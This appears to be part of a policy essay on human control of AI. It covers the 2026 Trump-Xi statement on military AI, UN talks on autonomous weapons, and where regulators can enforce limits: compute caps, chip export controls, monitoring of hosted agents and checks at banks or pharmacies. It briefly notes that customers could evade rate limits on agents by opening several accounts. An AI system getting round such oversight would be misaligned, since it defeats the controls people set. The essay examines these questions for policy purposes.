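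Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as ensuring that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

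This is the nearest that the two strongest AI powers have come to a shared limit on autonomy, but Bessent's wording leaves a lot out. He also said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would allow a general to launch 1,000 drones that each pick their own target. It would also allow most uses of an autonomous weapon as Anews describes it, since a person switches the weapon on. Bessent did not describe any inspections, and even an inspector with access to both armies would again have to establish how carefully somebody had read a screen.

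Other signs from Shenzhen were mixed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. These statements are compatible if he wants each country to regulate itself, but then neither country can count on the other to hold back.

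### The talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are a precedent for an international rule about autonomy. Governments have held them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

At the treaty's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) attributes the failure to do so mainly to Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The conference agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022.

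The next review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate.

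The mandate is better than the one from 2021 because the experts now have to draft something, but it is still a discouraging precedent. The subject was narrow and most governments were in favour, yet the countries with the most to gain from the weapons could say no. A treaty against AI systems that act would cover far more activities, and many more countries would have something to lose.

Alternatively, Human Rights Watch suggests that willing countries could write their own treaty, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that join. It might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but an army that expects to fight a country outside the treaty would still face pressure to react faster than a person can.

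### What regulators can see

A rule that applies to every user is much harder to enforce than rules aimed at other parts of the process, because inspectors would have to check every user.

Training one of the strongest models from scratch is extremely expensive, so few organisations can do it, and they cannot easily hide it. A cluster of 10,000 B200 chips, roughly the size at which Aguirre's proposed speed limit would apply, uses about 10 megawatts before cooling, at a kilowatt per chip. About 8,000 American homes use that much electricity. A regulator could find the site from its power bill and check a compute cap there without reading private communications.

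Governments already try to control access to the chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. The restrictions rest on the assumption that a state can track computing power across borders. But they serve the rivalry between the US and China, and may make cooperation harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the threats to the two countries' recent thaw.

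Regulators can also enforce rules on hosted models. AI Frontiers notes that a platform can monitor its customers and shut down serious abuse, which nobody can do for a model on a private computer. A developer could close the account of an agent that was breaking into websites, or limit each account to one answer a minute. Ten actions would then take ten minutes, and letting the agent act without a person would lose much of its benefit. Developers who sell agents don't want to impose such a limit, so the law would have to require it. Customers could get round it by opening several accounts.

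An agent usually needs someone else's system to do anything valuable. A bank can cap payments and a pharmacy can refuse a prescription whether the request comes from a person, a hosted agent or a privately run one, much as brokers check every order before it reaches an exchange.

These points could support four kinds of rule:

| Rule | Who has to comply | What an inspector can check | What it would miss |
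|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and caps for large training runs | A few developers | Chips, electricity and training records | Smaller models, and large ones trained in countries without the rule |
| Tests before the release of open weights | Developers of open models | The model itself, while only the developer has it | Dangers that appear after users modify it |
| Duties to monitor agents and cut off harmful ones | Companies that host models | Logs and closed accounts | Models on private computers |
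| Checks where an action takes effect | Banks, brokers, pharmacies and similar firms | Requests that the firm blocked or allowed | Actions that need no such firm, such as misleading e-mails |

None of the four obliges the invoice firm to keep a person in charge. A narrower version of the answer-only rule might still be enforceable if it covered only developers and their newest hosted models. The law could require a developer to refuse requests that feed the results of actions back to such a model, and inspectors could test this by running an agent loop themselves. If open models stay 3 to 12 months behind and nobody restricts their release, the rule would keep the most capable systems away from agent software for about that long.
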